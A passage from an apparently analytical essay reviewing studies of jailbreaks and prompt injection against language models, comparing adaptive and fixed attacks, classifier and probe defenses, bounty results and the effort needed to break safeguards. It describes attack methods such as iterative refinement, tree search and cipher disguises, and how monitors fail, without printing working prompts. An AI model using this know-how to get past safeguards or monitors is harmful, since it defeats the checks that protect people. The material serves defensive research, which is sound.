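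The researchers compared people with the automated search on 29 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each challenge, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because a crowd gets many independent starts and the search had only one. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Skilled people therefore seem a little better than this program, and large groups are better still.

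In the same competition, no more than 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, though entrants still broke that challenge. MELON cut the per-submission success rate for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, so entrants needed about 28 times as many submissions per success. On several other models, submissions succeeded more often with a defense than without one, presumably because different people put different amounts of effort into each challenge. The per-submission rates are too noisy to support strong conclusions about any single defense, but they do show how a defense could force attackers to make more attempts and still be broken eventually in every case.

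### Learning or just retrying

An attacker with hundreds of attempts might succeed by luck. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tried to separate luck from learning. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model has a routine job and a rule to follow, such as never revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered the earlier ones. The defender started each round with no memory of the earlier ones, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

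| Defender | Broken in round one | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range for the 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their ICML 2026 abstract. By either range, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the failures. The rates were still climbing at round 15.

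Some of this gap exists because the researchers, while developing the test, favored scenarios in which attacks could succeed over several rounds. The jump from 0% to 8% or more therefore isn't typical of other tasks.

The control experiment is better evidence. On three scenarios, an attacker with access to its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. The same attacker without that history won none of 36, although it also had 15 attempts in each. All 540 of those attempts failed, so retrying alone doesn't explain the result.

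Memory also helped the defender. In another set of contests, the attacker won 57% of the time against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 31% of the time against one that kept the conversation in memory. This improvement required no retraining, but a real attacker can erase the defender's memory by opening a new conversation.

Jain and colleagues also added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it, and then let the attacker try again. The attacker's success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. In one scenario its wins fell from 13 in 45 to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 in 45. This is a better result for a prompting defense than Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because the attacker had only 15 attempts.

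The researchers also replayed successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again on the same model 67% of the time and on a different model 12% of the time. Someone who copies a published attack can therefore often reuse it against the original model, but usually has to adapt it for another.

### Why fixed tests flatter some defenses

Prompt injection defenses lose different amounts when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on two small open-weight models. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

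Part of the rise could come from easier test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones required so many more resources that the researchers ran them on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in those cases.

The averages over all the attacks help to show how much. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, including RETA, the defense that He and colleagues designed themselves:

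| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but had no visible effect on the adaptive ones. The change of test cases can't by itself explain this, because the two sets of attacks did about equally well with no defense. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching performed almost the same on both sets. The largest losses were among defenses that had done well by recognizing familiar attacks, which are the defenses a fixed test makes look best.

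RETA trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. The attacker can rewrite the hidden instructions but not the request. To produce training examples, He and colleagues used an attacker model rewarded both for succeeding and for trying something new. Without the second reward, an attacker model tends to repeat one trick, and the defender learns to stop only that trick.

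Adaptive attacks against RETA succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and no attack reached 10%. The Qwen model still completed 61% of its ordinary tasks, down from 62%. When RETA failed, the model sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway, and sometimes rejected information that the user needed.

This is the best result for any defense in the study, and it suggests that a frozen defense can resist attacks it has never seen. But RETA's designers also ran the attacks on it, and the hardest attack's 7.5% success rate on the Qwen model is just three of 40 cases. Several of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked this good in their designers' own tests. MetaSecAlign let through 12.5% of adaptive attacks in this study but 96% in Nasr and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and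 different attacks. RETA's low rates should count only as promising until an independent team with a large budget has tried to break it.

### Automated jailbreaks of Claude models

Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. The largest study of jailbreaks against leading models with fixed defenses is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1. A panel of five AI models evaluated the answers, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

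The study used four attack methods, two of them adaptive. Iterative refinement repeatedly revises one prompt in response to refusals, and tree search explores several versions at once and drops the weak ones. The two fixed methods were a single persuasive rewrite of the request and a set of standard disguises such as ciphers.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
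| Iterative refinement | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Standard disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The two adaptive methods produced 92% of the 620 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 and 76% of the 1,315 of Opus 4.8. The refinement campaign against Fable 5 covered only about half of the subcategories, so a full run would probably have produced a larger share.

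Fable 5.1 is an exception. The persuasive rewrite, which doesn't use the model's replies, worked almost as often as the tree search. Franco used a newer attacker model in that round, which may explain some of the rise from 0.4% to 7.6%, but probably not all of it. A new version of a model can evidently be more vulnerable than the old one to a fixed attack that takes little effort, so neither adaptive attacks nor older models are always the main concern.

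The table probably exaggerates how much adapting helped. One attempt by tree search can involve many prompts, while one disguise is a single prompt. Also, about half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round. In the standard method, the attacker sends that round before seeing any reply, so those successes reflect good writing more than adaptation.

The totals also depend on the judges. The first version of the study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), appeared in June and used a majority vote of three judges. It counted 1,620 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 702 of Fable 5. In the revised version, tree search and persuasion attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 10.4% of the time overall if one judge is enough to count a success, and 1.4% if all five must agree. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models regardless of how many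 judges had to agree.

Franco attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search to its empty replies. In the matched tests, Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the attack prompts, while Opus 4.8 did so for 91%. Among prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded against the two models at almost the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply still protects against misuse, but whether it is a good defense depends on how many ordinary users also get no answer, which the study didn't measure.

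Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable". There is good evidence that an automated attacker can find some harmful answers in every category, but not that it can reliably get a particular answer, since tree search failed on 95% of requests to Fable 5. Franco also didn't look for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI looked for one in Fable 5 with fixed attacks and found none. The two results are compatible because a model can have many narrow weaknesses without one jailbreak that exploits them all.

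The 5% is not an upper limit either, because Franco's attackers were fairly small open-weight models and the tree went only three levels deep. In Nasr and colleagues' study, frozen defenses usually fell to a much larger search, but the attackers mostly had to make an agent take some unwanted action, such as sending an email, rather than get dangerous knowledge from a model trained to withhold it. So my first prediction's claim that unattended defenses almost always fall has strong support for the published add-ons, but much weaker support for the refusals of the best models.

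### What a successful jailbreak is worth

A jailbroken model may answer a question and get it wrong. Judges often can't tell, because checking instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers.

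They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

Accuracy is measured only on questions that the jailbroken model answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school math problems. Under the most damaging attack, in which another model iteratively rewrites the prompt, it solved roughly 8%, a relative drop of about 91%. The largest drop in the study was 92%. Yet some attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions. How often an attack got past the refusal was a poor predictor of how good the answers would be.

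Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote math problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training would make it refuse. Jailbreaks then reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which seemed to suggest that progress in AI would not eliminate the loss.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding.

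The most effective attack on Anthropic's classifiers was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method by Davies and colleagues. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning by only 2%. Prompts that were better at evading the classifier didn't produce worse answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. This finding is more credible because Anthropic could defend its safeguards more easily if jailbreaks did make answers worse.

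The two studies tested different attacks, so they disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. Zhu and colleagues used ready-made templates that could be built without a language model. They left out iterative refinement and tree search, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt. These two methods were among the most damaging in the Zurich study and produced most of Franco's jailbreaks. None of these studies measured how much the two methods degrade a current model's answers, so Franco's confirmed answers could be close to the model's best or considerably worse.

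Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, even in the strongest models. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training carried out a longer biology task as an agent. Jailbreaks cut its performance by 40% on average. The small loss on multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how much performance a jailbroken model loses in real work.

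### Bans, repairs and long projects

In all these experiments, a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker. The median successful attack on Gemini with PIGuard took 46 queries. If each of the 45 failures before the success carried a 1% chance of a ban, an account would survive them all 64% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would survive less than 1% of the time. Bans are less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker can practice on a private copy of the agent and plant only the finished text.

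Limiting queries or giving the attacker less information would have a similar effect. Nasr and colleagues gave their search access to each filter's confidence score, which showed whether a change had helped even when the filter still blocked the attempt. A commercial service has no reason to reveal such a score. Someone who hides instructions in a stranger's email may not even learn what the agent did with them.

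Nobody repairs the defense during these experiments, so they measure how long an attacker takes to find a weakness but not how long that weakness stays useful.

Some omissions favor the defender instead. The automated attackers worked alone, usually for a short time, and some were commercial models that sometimes refuse to write an attack. Real attackers can share what they find and combine human ideas with automated search.

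Nearly all the studies score one request at a time, but a person trying to build a weapon would need many good answers in a row. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers, the attacker can't check them, and the model is normally right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, all 20 will be correct 36% of the time. A jailbreak tax of 2% lowers that to 24%, and a tax of 7.7% lowers it to 7%. The jailbreak also has to work on all 20 requests. An attack that succeeds on only a scattered 5% of requests would almost never work on all 20. A universal jailbreak with a low tax would leave the attacker nearly as well off as someone using a model with no safeguards.

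## Experiments in which the defense is updated too

An experiment with a frozen defense ends once the attacker wins, but a developer running a live service can study the winning attack, change the safeguard and make the attacker start again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published tests of several ways to do this, mostly on their own models.

### Training a classifier from a written list

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and developers have few real examples of people asking for help with weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic generates examples. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, and allowed topics include high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes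 requests and answers for every entry. Software translates and rewords them and puts them in the styles of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds more. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all these examples, plus a large pool of harmless requests. To cover a new danger, it edits the list and repeats the process.

The first system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The second scored the answer after every token, so it could stop the model partway through.

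Anthropic tested a prototype on human attackers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. Many of the best reports gained points by padding the answer or rewording the question until it was nearly harmless, so the prototype was probably somewhat stronger than it appears from the scores. One apparent success came from a software bug that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

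But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use. Anthropic built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. However, the attack success rate was measured on fixed prompts, and the human attackers had faced only the prototype.

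### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by classifiers that covered chemical weapons and apparently used the more permissive design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page on the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions in one week. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

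The prototype had lasted two months. The most likely reason is its very high refusal rate, but the challenge was also easier for attackers in other ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. The challenge also had more participants and fewer questions.

Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. It said that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers if it found a gap. The challenge was therefore another test of a static defense, which participants eventually broke. Breaking it took thousands of hours of combined effort, whereas a program needed at most a few dozen queries to break most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

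### Rebuilding the system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers found two kinds of successful attack on the first system. Some attacks got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent material, while others got past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer. Both kinds worked because neither classifier read the request and the answer together.

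Such attacks often made the model much less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests that someone could find a third attack that weakens the model even less.

The repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. This increased the safeguard's computation by 50%. The engineers then put a lighter classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation but doesn't block the user, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. The final version uses a probe as its first stage, which needs even less computation.

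New rounds of human attackers tried to break each version. A flaw counted as serious if one attack got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions:

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Attempts per flaw | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty program | Traffic refused | Relative compute cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
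| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system withstood almost four times as many attempts per flaw as the first, but that figure rests on a single flaw. If the final system were no better than the first, attackers making 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three later systems together give firmer evidence that rebuilding helped. They had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The comparison is still rough, because the questions, the bounties and the model behind the classifiers changed between rounds.

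People who succeeded against the rebuilt defenses weren't clearly slower. The four universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own estimates. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but serious flaws in the two-stage system took an average of 33, and the only serious flaw in the final system took 30. These figures leave out everyone who gave up, so rebuilding may have mostly reduced the share of people who ever succeed.

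The zeros in the table cover only the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final system by January 2026, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. That is less than half the time the public spent on the 2025 challenge, including the hours after its first universal jailbreak.

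### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe is a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

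A probe that reacts to single tokens would block many innocent conversations, because a word can look alarming at first and turn out to be harmless. Anthropic therefore trains its probe on the average score over 16 tokens. It also gives more weight in training to the tokens the probe scores highest for harm, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns dangerous.

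The probe also helps keep the layers of a defense from missing the same attacks. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had never used in training. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers, even though the two classifiers took more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same test data, which slightly inflates the result. The attacks were also fixed, and an attacker who sets out to beat the probe and the classifier together might find more weaknesses that they share.

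Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal representations than over its output. Google's experience, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. Its researchers built probes to detect requests for help with hacking, which is difficult because a criminal's request may look very much like a security engineer's.

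Their probes worked well on short prompts but poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over a whole prompt, 50 harmful tokens in a document of 10,000 contribute only half a percent of the total. The researchers replaced the average with a score based on the highest-scoring tokens, which made the probes better at finding a short harmful passage in a long text. They also used the probe alone for clear cases and sent doubtful ones to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

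Google has put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini models. The researchers trained the probes on varied data and tested them against automated red-teaming, but they write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

The two companies' results don't flatly contradict each other. Google's probes read only the user's input, while Anthropic's also follow the model's answer. Anthropic's good result against human attackers was for the whole system, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work alone. The safer conclusion is that probes make it practical to monitor all traffic and add some protection to a stronger classifier, but a probe alone is still a weak defense against an attacker who adapts to it.

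### Repair from a few examples

Rebuilding a system takes months, and *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) was an early test of a quicker method. The defender waits for a new jailbreak to appear, has a language model generate many variations of it, and retrains a filter on them. This is meant to block a whole family of attacks after the defender has seen only a few examples.

Developers now do something similar on live services, as Anthropic did with the classifier it retrained in June 2026. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response program and retests old jailbreaks on each new model in case a gap has reopened. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found no material weakening against old jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits in its benchmark. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added mitigations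 for these but did not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after. On this evidence, repairs hold up reasonably well against variations of an old attack, as Peng and colleagues hoped, but protect less well against new kinds of attack.

Some repairs are much quicker than others. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarizing the companies' work with government testers, reports that OpenAI took one business day to fix two software flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. US testers had combined these flaws with an attack on the model itself and succeeded about half the time. British and US testers also attacked successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and their findings led to small adjustments of the filters and to changes in the architecture. Getting a classifier to read requests and answers together required designing a new classifier system.

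### Training an attacker to harden the model

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company built to generate attacks for training, because human testers are too slow to produce the very large numbers that developers need. The model is mainly used for prompt injection, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, by self-play against defending models that learn at the same time. In each exercise, the attacker controls something a model might read, such as an email or part of a web page. Training rewards the attacker when it succeeds and the defenders when they resist and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find others. OpenAI used about as much computation on this as on some of its largest post-training runs.

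After training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. It found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. After practicing on a simulation, it also successfully attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceled another customer's order.

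OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. An early version of GPT-Red had found a type of attack that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

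These are large gains, but GPT-Red generated the attacks used in training and much of the test. Although the test scenarios were new to the model, it had already been trained on the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. Results from Gray Swan, an outside company that collects attacks through public competitions, give some idea of how much this matters. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, which also use GPT-Red, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a little over threefold.

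The two tests count failures differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. But if the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would imply a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, which is still less than fourfold. Training against an automated attacker evidently helped against other people's attacks too, but much less than OpenAI's own tests suggest.

### From 59% to 91.5%

The same caution applies to OpenAI's headline figure on jailbreaks. On its cybersecurity tests, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra, so the share of requests that got through fell by a factor of almost five, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect it in public use.

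Older models are bound to do badly on OpenAI's fixed prompts, since attacker models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of all the prompts an attacker might write. If a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the first model, the first model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%, even though the two are equally robust.

Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had never used to produce training data, so Astra's high score is less likely to come from familiarity with its training attacks. The tests are still biased, though, because their prompts were chosen for having beaten older models.

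The adaptive tests are better evidence, because OpenAI says their attackers were quite different from the ones it had trained against. Astra did better than earlier models in these tests too. Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra with its full safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the attack to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the work. The firms were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't learn.

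So Astra is probably harder to jailbreak than Sol, but the 59% and 91.5% figures don't show by how much. Old jailbreaks are a good test of whether earlier repairs still work. How well they predict resistance to new jailbreaks depends on how similar the new ones are, and a capable attacker will try to make them different. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped over 95% of a large, varied set of jailbreak prompts, including styles absent from their training, but the public found a universal jailbreak within a week.

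### Ten tries against a layered defense

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) measures this gap. The researchers froze their revised design, which protects every request, and attacked it in two ways, with one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful goals and with an attacker model that had ten tries at each goal.

| Defense on Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed prompt | Ten tries | Harmless requests refused |
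|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The layered defense did best under both attacks. It cut the attack success rate by a factor of 3.5 against fixed prompts, but by a factor of only 1.7 against an attacker with ten tries. On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, testing with fixed prompts ranked two of the defenses in the wrong order.

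Most of the increase came from retrying, not from learning. In a sample of 100 goals on the Qwen model, an attacker that never saw the replies reached 41 despite the layered defense. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, retrying without a memory of earlier attempts achieved nothing. The attacker here was a small model that may have been poor at learning from failure, and its targets were small models that were easier to break by luck. But the tries were far from independent, since ten independent tries at 9.7% each would succeed 64% of the time. Some goals must have been much harder than others.

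The answer check has a weakness because the protected model does the checking. A model that doesn't recognize an answer as harmful while writing it may also miss the harm when rereading it. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a separately trained classifier is a better way to avoid shared blind spots, but it requires a team that can train both.

This experiment is weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could achieve, because the models were old and small and everything ran on consumer hardware. It is more relevant to someone who downloads an open-weight model and has to protect it cheaply, without a team to repair it later.

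### What the updates cost

The layered defense roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests on the Qwen model and more than tripled them on Llama, from 8.0% to 25.6%. The test prompts were harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Still, someone who runs a small model with this defense would get modest protection in exchange for a large increase in mistaken refusals.

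Anthropic, by contrast, reduced both refusals and the computing its safeguard needs. In a month-long trial in which the classifiers scored real requests without blocking them, its final system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. At a million requests a day, that is 500 refusals, some of which were presumably correct. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop doesn't come from the new design, because the separate classifiers in the later comparison refused only 0.073% after engineers had reset their thresholds. The new design contributed more to the reduction in computing. The safeguard now adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

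OpenAI's stricter model, Astra, shows more of a trade-off. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also allowed fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3%, down from 99%. In cybersecurity, Astra with its normal settings completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. With the special access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The model kept most of this ability, but people who hadn't yet proved who they were could use little of it.

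Developers also search extensively for weaknesses before anyone else finds them. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reported 200,000 hours for one part of the work, counting only the computation by the model under attack. Greater capability doesn't seem to make models robust without such work. Davies found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

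### Contests with many rounds

Self-play has by far the most rounds, since GPT-Red and its defenders kept adapting to each other throughout training, but OpenAI has published mainly the end results. Over six months, OpenAI also trained a series of stronger attackers and used them on each new model from GPT-5.3 onward, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks after it had finished training GPT-Red, so the 0.05% failure rate comes from an attacker that had not been updated against GPT-5.6.

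The contest over Anthropic's four systems was shorter, but people attacked each version afresh. Serious flaws became rarer after the first system but never disappeared. Here too, the defender chose when each round ended, and the number of attack attempts ranged from 198,000 to 695,000. A fairer test would give both sides a fixed budget for each round and let the attackers go last as often as the defenders.

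In both contests the developer had much more information than it would have against a real opponent. It could see every failed attempt, and it knew when an attack had succeeded. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so some repairs in public use will start late or never. However, the testers often had help that a criminal wouldn't. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards and access to the private reasoning of its monitors, and let it switch off some layers to study the others. OpenAI's own testers had similar access when they searched for jailbreaks of Astra, the model that followed GPT-5.6, and they found the new techniques that OpenAI then had to mitigate.

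## How long and how much money it takes to break production safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI set the rules for most tests of their own updated safeguards. Outside groups have also attacked finished commercial products, and a few have recorded the hours or dollars they spent. These records are the closest equivalent for language models to historians' tables of how long sieges lasted.

### Why a yes or no isn't enough

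Attackers can break nearly every model, so measuring how much time and money a break takes is more informative than recording whether one is possible. One model may fall to a public trick in ten minutes, while another takes a specialist three weeks. Time and money also suggest who is likely to succeed, since a criminal gang can pay someone to work for a month but a curious amateur may give up after an evening.

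People may disagree about whether a safeguard has been broken. Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Anthropic's draft severity scale grades jailbreaks on five levels, from informational to critical, based partly on how easily an attacker could discover the jailbreak and how much effort it would take to turn it into a working attack. The grade also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would get the lowest grade.

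Testers usually measure how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, because a narrow one may have been found by luck and be useless for the attacker's next request. The results still depend on the attacker's skill and prior knowledge, and on when the testers stopped. A team that gives up after 74 hours learns only that it would have needed more time.

### The Institute's timed tests

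By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for each system it had attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The 10 minutes and seven hours that Davies described come from this work. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the two models came out six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Jailbreaking the second model took about 40 times as much expert effort. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The Institute expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours to develop the second one.

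Two models are too few to establish a trend. If the effort had kept rising fortyfold every six months, breaking the next model would have taken about 280 hours. In 2026 the Institute's experts broke the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours, so seven hours evidently hadn't become the minimum for a leading model on every subject. Safeguards may still have been improving, because biology is easier to defend than cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Institute also published an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems of the time.

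Among models released at about the same time, some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours to break. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of this difference to how much effort each company put into its defenses and which of its products got the best ones.

Even within a single model, the testers often found it much easier to get harmful answers outside biology, partly because some monitors cover only one kind of misuse. A few harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Open-weight models took about as little time to break as the poorly defended hosted ones.

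Making a model more capable can even help an attacker, because the model may then understand codes that a weaker monitor can't. Ball and colleagues used this gap in their proof.

### FAR.AI's price list

The Institute's comparison doesn't name the models, so nobody can use it to choose between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of fixed attacks against four leading models, which it named.

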